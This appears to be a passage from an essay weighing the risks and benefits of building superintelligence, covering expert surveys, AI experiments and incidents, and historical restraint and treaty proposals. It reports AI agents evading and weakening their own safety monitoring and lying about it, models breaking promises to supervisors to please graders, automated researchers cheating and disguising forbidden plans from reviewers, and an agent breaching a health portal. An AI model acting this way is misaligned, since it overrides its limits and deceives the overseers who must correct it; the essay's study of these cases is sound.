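A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in the next year. If safety work removes a tenth of the launch risk each year, a year's delay improves her chance of living to benefit whenever the launch risk is above about 0.7 per cent. An 85-year-old has roughly a 10 per cent chance of dying in the next year, so a delay helps him only if the launch risk is above about 53 per cent. At any risk between those two figures, she would be better off with a delay and he would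 be better off without one. This is a problem for anyone who wants universal consent, and Häggström asks only for a solid majority's consent. But a majority can't consent for the people it outvotes, so even a fair vote would leave some people facing a risk of death they had refused.

The usual reply is that forgoing superintelligence also causes deaths, and that the people who die waiting for a cure haven't consented either. If a cure was possible and the world decided not to look for it, they might reasonably question everyone else's right to make that decision.

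The reply has little force against a company that chooses not to build superintelligence. Such a company leaves people with the diseases they already had, and nobody has a duty to risk other people's lives to find a cure. The reply has more force against a government that bans superintelligence, because the ban would stop others from trying to save themselves. Many people think it is wrong to forbid a dying patient to take an experimental drug, and the ban would be a little like that.

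But a patient who takes an experimental drug risks only their own life, whereas a launch would risk everyone's. The deaths a ban would allow are a strong reason to keep the ban no longer than necessary and to look for safer cures in the meantime. They would justify a launch over people's objections only if letting people die of old age were as serious a wrong as killing them, and very few people believe that.

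## What surveys and present AI systems show about harm and benefit

How much risk people should accept depends partly on whose interests count, but the size of the risk is a question of fact. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence is indirect, mostly what experts expect and how present AI systems behave.

### What AI researchers expect

In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half thought it negligible and most of the rest thought it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recall this poll and report one that they carried out in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a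 typical person, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The average answers were:

| Group | Replies | Extremely good | Fairly good | Neutral | Fairly bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
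| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

Overall, the experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. But two-thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most-cited authors put this chance at 21 per cent, and they rated an existential catastrophe a third as likely as respondents from the AGI conferences did.

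A decade later, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger survey, conducted in October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The survey asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, a 5 per cent chance, and 38 per cent gave it at least 10 per cent.

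Nearly half of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 per cent chose a slower rate than the current one and 39 per cent chose a faster one.

These answers do not measure the net value of advanced AI, because nobody asked the researchers how the world would fare without it. The answers also depend on the precautions each researcher expects people to take. Someone who thinks a superintelligence built today would kill everyone, but expects misalignment to be solved first, could honestly answer 5 per cent. The numbers are therefore poor evidence either that AI would be safe whoever built it or that it is harmful in itself.

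### How much do the answers depend on who is asked, and how?

Grace and colleagues put differently worded questions to randomly chosen groups. The median answer was 5 per cent for the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 10 per cent for the chance of the same disaster happening because people couldn't control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Perhaps people found a specific story easier to believe.

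Questions about timing produced a bigger discrepancy. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but not at every occupation until 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The 5 per cent figure is better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how large the danger is.

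Some experts reject the questions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in Grace and colleagues' survey because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that every respondent answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and that four different wordings gave similar results. This is a good answer to anyone who blames a single loaded question, but a weaker one to Dietterich, because all four wordings mentioned human extinction.

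People who choose to hear about AI risk can give very different answers from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median of about 50 per cent when asked nearly the same question before the event began. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least worried. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who are already worried are more likely to learn them.

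In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while AI experts put it at 3 per cent. Superforecasters earned their record on events that happen fairly often, and nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, so their skill doesn't settle how likely it is.

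### Forecasts from 2026

The newest forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes many people who don't build AI. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, as well as 63 computer scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's views on harm in May and June 2026. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives its views on benefits a few weeks later. In the "slow" scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the "rapid" one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert forecasts were:

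| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 2% | 10% |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The first two rows allow a rough comparison of harm and benefit. Someone who would otherwise live for 85 years breaks even on a chance of living for 95 when the risk of immediate death is:

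1 − 85/95 ≈ 10.5 per cent

Rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and many people might survive one. A person who cared only about length of life might therefore narrowly prefer rapid progress. But people alive today would bear much of the risk, and many of those who would enjoy the longer lives in 2100 have not been born. Anyone who counts future generations needs to know how many of these catastrophes would end in extinction, which the institute did not ask.

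These experts expect much smaller benefits than Bostrom assumes in his models, where a successful launch adds more than 1,300 years to the average life. Their forecasts also give little support to his assumption that life might become twice as good. People around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025, and the panel's median forecasts for 2040 were only about 5.5 to 5.6 across most groups and scenarios. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The 18th Future of Digital Life Experts Canvassing*, half the experts expected AI to change the experience of being human about equally for better and worse by 2035. Of the rest, more expected a change for the worse than for the better.

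Surveys of AI risk can give very different results depending on how they define catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. LEAP's median expert gave at most a 1 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. These results conflict less than they seem to, because MIT counted $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic. MIT also reported averages, which a few very worried experts can raise well above the median.

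Experts may also underestimate how quickly AI will gain new abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert on the panel expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. One model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. But even if experts misjudge how fast AI will improve, they may still be right about how dangerous it will be.

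### What are the two sides disagreeing about?

Koçak and colleagues studied where arguments about AI risk diverge, using 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. Two language models separately broke each guest's arguments into premises, and a third reconciled the results. The models sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. They then checked more than 9,000 pairs of arguments, each pairing an optimistic argument about existential risk with a pessimistic one, for premises that could not both be true.

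The table covers only the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other disagreements. The last column gives the share that Koçak and colleagues would expect if speakers were equally likely to disagree about every premise.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
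| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, agrees with Roman Yampolskiy that human extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop defences, such as personal assistants that block manipulative messages much like a spam filter. Yampolskiy thinks people would get no second chance after a fatal mistake. In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, guests disagreed more often about what counts as a good human relationship.

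Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the models probably read the transcripts well. The greater difficulty is that most of these guests argued about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, not how large a chance of catastrophe would be worth accepting for longer lives. Bostrom and Häggström could disagree about the second question even if they agreed on every forecast.

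If the dispute about danger is mostly about causes and forecasts, evidence should help resolve it, though perhaps not quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger discussed their differences. Koçak and colleagues note that months of this kind of discussion produced little agreement.

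### Do models learn to please their graders?

One disputed causal claim is MIRI's view that training doesn't determine a system's aims, so a system that seems honest may only want its grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that built up the model's abilities without safety training. During the run, an automated grader scored the model's answers, and training reinforced whatever scored well.

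The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could complete its work only by breaking the promise. The copies broke it this often:

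| What the grader rewarded in the documents | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

A model that did what its developers wanted would have broken its promise more often in the second row, where the leaders wanted the task finished. The late version broke it less often there, and the grader influenced its behaviour far more than the early version's. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between users, leaders and the law changed much less.

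This is good evidence that training for ability can make a model care about its grader's approval, which is what MIRI fears. It is limited evidence about the AI that people use, because OpenAI did not release these versions, the tests covered a narrow range of tasks, and the trend was weak or uncertain in some of them. The experiment also can't show that a desire for approval would grow into a desire for power.

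The 9 per cent also has a more hopeful reading. A model that acts to gain approval will usually be honest if its grader rewards honesty, so developers could concentrate on building better graders. But the grader has to be able to recognise a dishonest answer, which would be much harder if the system understood its work far better than the grader did. Once the system was acting on its own, nobody might be grading it at all.

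### Agents that got round their limits

AI systems also misbehave outside experiments. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

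Later in October, OpenAI described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

These cases fit MIRI's argument that a system built to finish difficult tasks will treat restrictions as obstacles. They don't show that any agent had a lasting aim of its own, though an agent can do damage without one. To judge how common such behaviour is, we would need the number of tasks, since nineteen cases would be alarming in a few thousand tasks but a very good record in many billions. Incident counts can also make a company that publishes its failures look worse than one that hides them.

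People eventually discovered these failures and could respond to them, as Agar expected with clumsy machines. But three months passed before Australia found out, which suggests that his gradual process of correction may be slower than he hoped. A more capable agent might do much more in that time, or hide what it had done.

### Can researchers repair the failures?

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do some of the repair work. They chose ten failures, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods and tried them on a small open model, for up to 48 hours. The researchers scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on a test:

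share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, closes half the gap to 100 per cent. A method's overall score was zero unless it improved results on every one of the several tests.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. Those methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For the seven failures on which experienced human researchers offered ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours each and no chance to revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

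In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent of the version that Anthropic released. The result gives some hope that people can use each generation of AI to make the next one safe. But Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and a superintelligence might be much further ahead of whatever was training it.

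The agents needed monitoring. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance, but in a few, the agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

Agents can work only on failures that somebody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive prolonged further reinforcement learning, the kind of training that made o3 focus more on its grader. A model that aimed for its grader's approval would also do well on a test of honesty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even agents that are not trying to sabotage the work could make systematic errors in safety research that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Developers would then launch a dangerous system believing it was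 safe.

Still, these results suggest that alignment failures are not hopeless. They give some support to Agar's prediction that AI research would produce its own solutions, at least for problems people can see.

### What AI has already done for people

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8 per cent. The AI did not cause more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent.

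The trial assigned women to AI-supported screening at random, so its comparison is much more reliable than a company's account of its own product. It has not yet shown that AI-supported screening reduces deaths. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. A program that reads scans has no long-term plans, and doctors still make the decisions, so its success supports Aguirre's case for building tools at least as much as it supports building superintelligence.

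Mathematics provides better evidence of what more general systems could do. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported that month in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. According to the conjecture, any smooth four-dimensional space that can be continuously deformed into a sphere can also be turned into one smoothly, without creases. The model constructed counterexamples, and a computer-checked proof confirms the main result.

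A machine that can settle a question like that might also make discoveries in biology, so the hope of great medical benefits has some basis. But doctors can't check a treatment for ageing the way mathematicians check a proof, which requires no trust in whoever wrote it. Checking that a superintelligence is safe could be harder still, because nobody has a proof to check and a failed trial might kill everyone.

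### What would change people's minds?

Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated should worry more if experiments like the one on o3 gave similar results for models that had completed their safety training, and if the effect grew from one generation to the next. They should also worry if agents evaded their limits more often per task as they became more capable. Outsiders could check this only if companies published how many tasks their agents perform as well as how many go wrong.

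Someone who expects a catastrophe should worry less if researchers become good at predicting AI failures. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast the failures of each new generation of AI from those of earlier ones. Researchers could publish such forecasts before every major release and then count the failures the forecasts missed. The comparison of AI with a young dragon depends on AI surprising us, so a long series of accurate forecasts would weaken the comparison. It would not refute it, because the most important change, to a system that could defeat humanity, would still lie ahead.

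Good behaviour in tests will become less convincing if models get better at recognising tests. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that. Evidence about what happens inside models would be harder to fake. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of attention to a grader in about 5 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's sampled training episodes, including some in which the model had written nothing about a grader. If such methods could reliably distinguish an honest model from one that behaves well only to gain approval, pessimists would have much less to fear from a system that behaved well only until it could do harm.

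Optimists should lower their expectations of AI's benefits if AI keeps making major discoveries but people's health hardly improves. Many of LEAP's forecasters already doubt that new treatments will do much to reduce malaria or tuberculosis in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep people from getting existing treatments. If narrow AI tools began to slow ageing in clinical trials, optimists would have less reason to take risks with superintelligence.

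LEAP's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Some of the forecasters expected governments to respond to a disaster like that with protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If such an event happened and governments did almost nothing, those forecasters would lose one of their main reasons for thinking the larger catastrophe unlikely.

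## Whether powerful technologies have been given up, and whether AI could be

From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace lists such vaccine research among valuable work that people have held back because of worries about safety or ethics. The list also includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, new recreational drugs, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Grace is partly guessing at how valuable each one is, but even a few correct guesses would refute the claim that people always build whatever is profitable.

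Most of these technologies still exist. Nuclear power, for example, supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. People who slow a technology keep developing it, and people who pause it intend to start again, so neither group forgoes it. Grace's list includes many technologies that were slowed but very few that were forgone.

Politicians often blur the difference between a pause and a ban. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, notes that "moratorium" sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban". A pause can also become a ban without anyone planning it. US rules once allowed federal money for research on in vitro fertilisation only if an ethics board had reviewed the project. The board lost its budget in 1980, and the money stayed blocked until 1993. Private clinics carried on with the research, and the government had little influence over what they did.

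### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a tumour-causing monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague, Robert Pollack, rang to talk him out of it, and Berg gave up the experiment. Within two years other researchers had made it much easier to combine DNA from different species. In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments of this kind until an international conference had assessed the dangers. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it.

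Scientists' voluntary pause on some genetic engineering experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California, and most of the scientists agreed to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American work in the field, issued guidelines the following year. The riskiest permitted experiments required airlocks and protective clothing. Others required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

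Cook-Deegan found no breaches of the moratorium but two breaches of the later guidelines. In 1977 two researchers in San Francisco each cloned a rat gene using a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. One of them, Axel Ullrich, had misunderstood the rules. He destroyed his bacteria, which contained the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned, and repeated the work with a different carrier. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the guidelines by putting recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had to resign as head of his department and lost several grants.

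In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) attributes the high compliance mostly to social pressure. Scientists also knew that the NIH could cut off their money, and that Congress might write harsher rules if they didn't write their own. Even companies followed the guidelines, although nothing obliged them to. But the scientists were eager to get back to work, and the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, so the rules soon became looser. Nobody found out whether the scientists would have stopped for good if the research had looked truly dangerous.

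### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned human baby since. Many countries forbid human cloning, but few people want a clone and no army needs one, so there has been little pressure to break the bans.

Editing the genes of embryos is more tempting, because it might prevent inherited diseases. Any changes, including mistakes, would pass to later generations. Germany made such editing a crime, while an American review committee said it would not "at present" consider proposals. Flinn (2025), in *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*, describes the practice as banned in the United States, across Europe and in much of the rest of the world.

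One scientist is known to have defied this consensus. In November 2018, He Jiankui announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, twin girls in China. Foong (2025) reports in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that he spent three years in prison and that China changed its law. He has since returned to gene-editing research, without the Chinese government's support. Other countries and most scientists condemned the experiment, rather than rushing to catch up with China as a simple race model might predict countries would.

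Companies may be harder to deter. In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations asked for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable human genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call six months later because businesses were trying to make the practice seem normal (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). A New York startup, Origin Genomics, is now testing its methods on cells and hopes to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). The restraint has lasted for decades, but no company has yet tested it by offering a safe product.

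### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. He gave up fairly little, because germs are unreliable weapons and America had nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, then banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. Nearly every country has joined the convention, but it has no inspectors.

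The Soviet Union helped to found the convention and secretly broke it with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. (The organisers at Asilomar had deliberately left biological warfare off their agenda.) In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

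AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the Soviet programme as its best example of a government secretly doing what nearly everyone condemns. The convention may still have restrained other countries, and it made biological weapons shameful enough that no government boasts of having them. But it could not stop a determined state that could hide its work in ordinary-looking laboratories.

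### Nuclear weapons

Many more countries have considered building nuclear weapons than have them. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas counts 31 to 38 national programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Nine countries have the weapons today, so about 22 to 29 gave up, or roughly three in four. This slightly overstates how many gave up a programme, since some had only considered one. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs and then dismantling them around 1990.

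Governments stopped pursuing the bomb for various reasons. Some relied on American protection or feared losing it, others found the bomb too expensive, and a few changed their minds when new leaders took over. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave them some assurance that their neighbours had stopped too, because inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a similar treaty for AI, acknowledges the exceptions. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and built the bomb anyway, and North Korea signed but later left.

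Nuclear powers have also chosen not to build some weapons they could imagine. Edward Teller, who championed the hydrogen bomb, proposed a weapon with about 670,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and nobody built it. But the countries that got the bomb first have kept it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limited how many countries have nuclear weapons, which is a great achievement if the danger grows with the number of owners. A similar limit on AI would not be enough for Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the first superintelligence would kill everyone.

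### How far can we trust such lists?

Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says many of them need much more study. He suspects the true number is larger. People remember the weapons governments built and the treaties they broke, but an abandoned plan may be recorded only in a footnote, if at all. People also tend to assume afterwards that a technology nobody built could never have worked. Some causes of delay are also easy to miss because they are absurd. For example, investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

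But some of Maas's cases involve technologies that didn't work very well, so they are not much evidence that people can give up technologies that do. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive, and missiles could do the same job. Teller's giant bomb had no obvious use that several smaller bombs couldn't serve. Maas says that electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but petrol cars could also go much further without stopping.

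Other cases involve only one country. Soviet officials stopped OGAS, a planned national computer network, but the world got the internet from America. In the early 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year effort to develop "machines that think", but companies are building them now. For each case on the list, it matters whether the whole world gave up the technology or only one potential developer did.

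AI Impacts looked closely at three clearly useful technologies: geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering might prevent $1–10 trillion of damage a year for a thousandth of that amount, yet scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that some countries lose $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year because of resistance to nuclear power. The main doubt, which AI Impacts recognises, is whether anyone in particular turned these gains down, since a company that cooled the planet, for example, could not charge everyone who benefited.

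The geoengineering case also shows how quickly a taboo can weaken. Scientists hardly discussed the subject until 2006, when a major climate journal opened the debate. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

### How AI differs

A company that builds better AI can charge for it immediately. This makes AI more tempting than geoengineering, and harder to stop than a weapon that earns nothing until it is finished. Maas thinks restraint was easier when a project needed years of work with an uncertain reward and nothing useful to sell along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. Neither is true of AI. Researchers have also built careers in AI, so a taboo like the one on geoengineering would come very late.

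A trained model is also a file, so anyone who steals one can copy it as often as they like, whereas every new atomic bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium. A developer who publishes a model can't take it back. People therefore need to stop before training a model that would be dangerous.

Nuclear treaties and restrictions on embryo editing have failed a few times, and the world survived. AI Impacts points out that a similar record may not be good enough for AI. Two nuclear power stations are about twice as worrying as one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, an AI treaty that worked as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have failed four times.

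AI is easier to control, at least for now, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's supply. The chips sit in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. This makes AI more like nuclear weapons, which need uranium or plutonium, than biological weapons, which need little more than a laboratory. Inspectors would still have to go inside, because a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one updating a search engine.

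### How a treaty against superintelligence would work

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, published their draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban the development of superintelligence, which they define for this purpose as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance what a new model will be able to do, so the draft limits how much computing people may use to train one. It counts this in floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform:

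| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approved methods, and with permission from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from exemptions for safe uses such as medical technology |

People could keep using existing models, but further training of them would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the overall maximum of 10²⁴.

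To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored buildings. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, anywhere else. Each H100 can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If a hidden cluster of 16 ran at half that speed, the time it needed to reach the upper limit would be:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 126 million seconds, or four years

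That is slow enough to give inspectors a good chance of finding it. The same cluster would pass the lower limit in about two weeks, so inspectors would probably miss some of the medium-sized runs that need permission.

Limits on computing would not work for long by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews,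 whistleblowers and intelligence work.

The United States and China would run the agreement together, and each could veto important decisions. Countries that refused to join would get no AI chips and might face sanctions. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could take further steps to disrupt the project. The draft doesn't specify these steps, but they would presumably include sabotage and, in the end, military force. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

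The agreement would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreed on how to align a superintelligence. That might take decades. Forgoing superintelligence until then goes much further than a pause.

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the draft includes serious measures against cheating. Scher and colleagues still list several ways it could fail, including secret state projects and new kinds of AI that need few chips. They also think partial versions would gain little time. If only America stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and if only America and China stopped, somebody else would in perhaps a couple of years.

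The bigger problem may be that the draft is already out of date. It was meant to take effect before AI could do much of the work of AI research. Scher and colleagues say that once such models exist, governments must control how people use them as well as how people train new ones, which means much more intrusive inspections. By September 2026, Amodei was saying that AI's ability to build its successors had been the main cause of faster progress since about that summer. An agreement made today would therefore probably need to be tougher than the draft.

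### What AI companies have offered

In October 2025, researchers, public figures and tens of thousands of others began signing a statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support for it. Max Tegmark argued for the same conditions. Like the draft treaty, the statement proposes to forgo the technology conditionally.

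Later proposals from people closer to the industry have mostly been about slowing down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can spread its development over a decade or so instead of a single year. Companies would let outsiders scrutinize almost everything except the models themselves. The same month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI research.

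In September Amodei gave up his view that a substantial slowdown was untenable. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the entire internet. He had thought a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Now he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

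Amodei proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed only to the first, which would let outsiders check on a slowdown but wouldn't cause one. He also says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His change of mind is therefore smaller than it sounds, though the view that nobody can slow AI down has lost one of its best-known advocates.

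His rivals quickly agreed. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, but still released it that month.

OpenAI then went a little further. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). This shows that a leading company can stop when it is frightened enough. But the eleven-day pause barely weakened OpenAI's competitive position, so we can't infer from it what the company would do if stopping meant falling behind.

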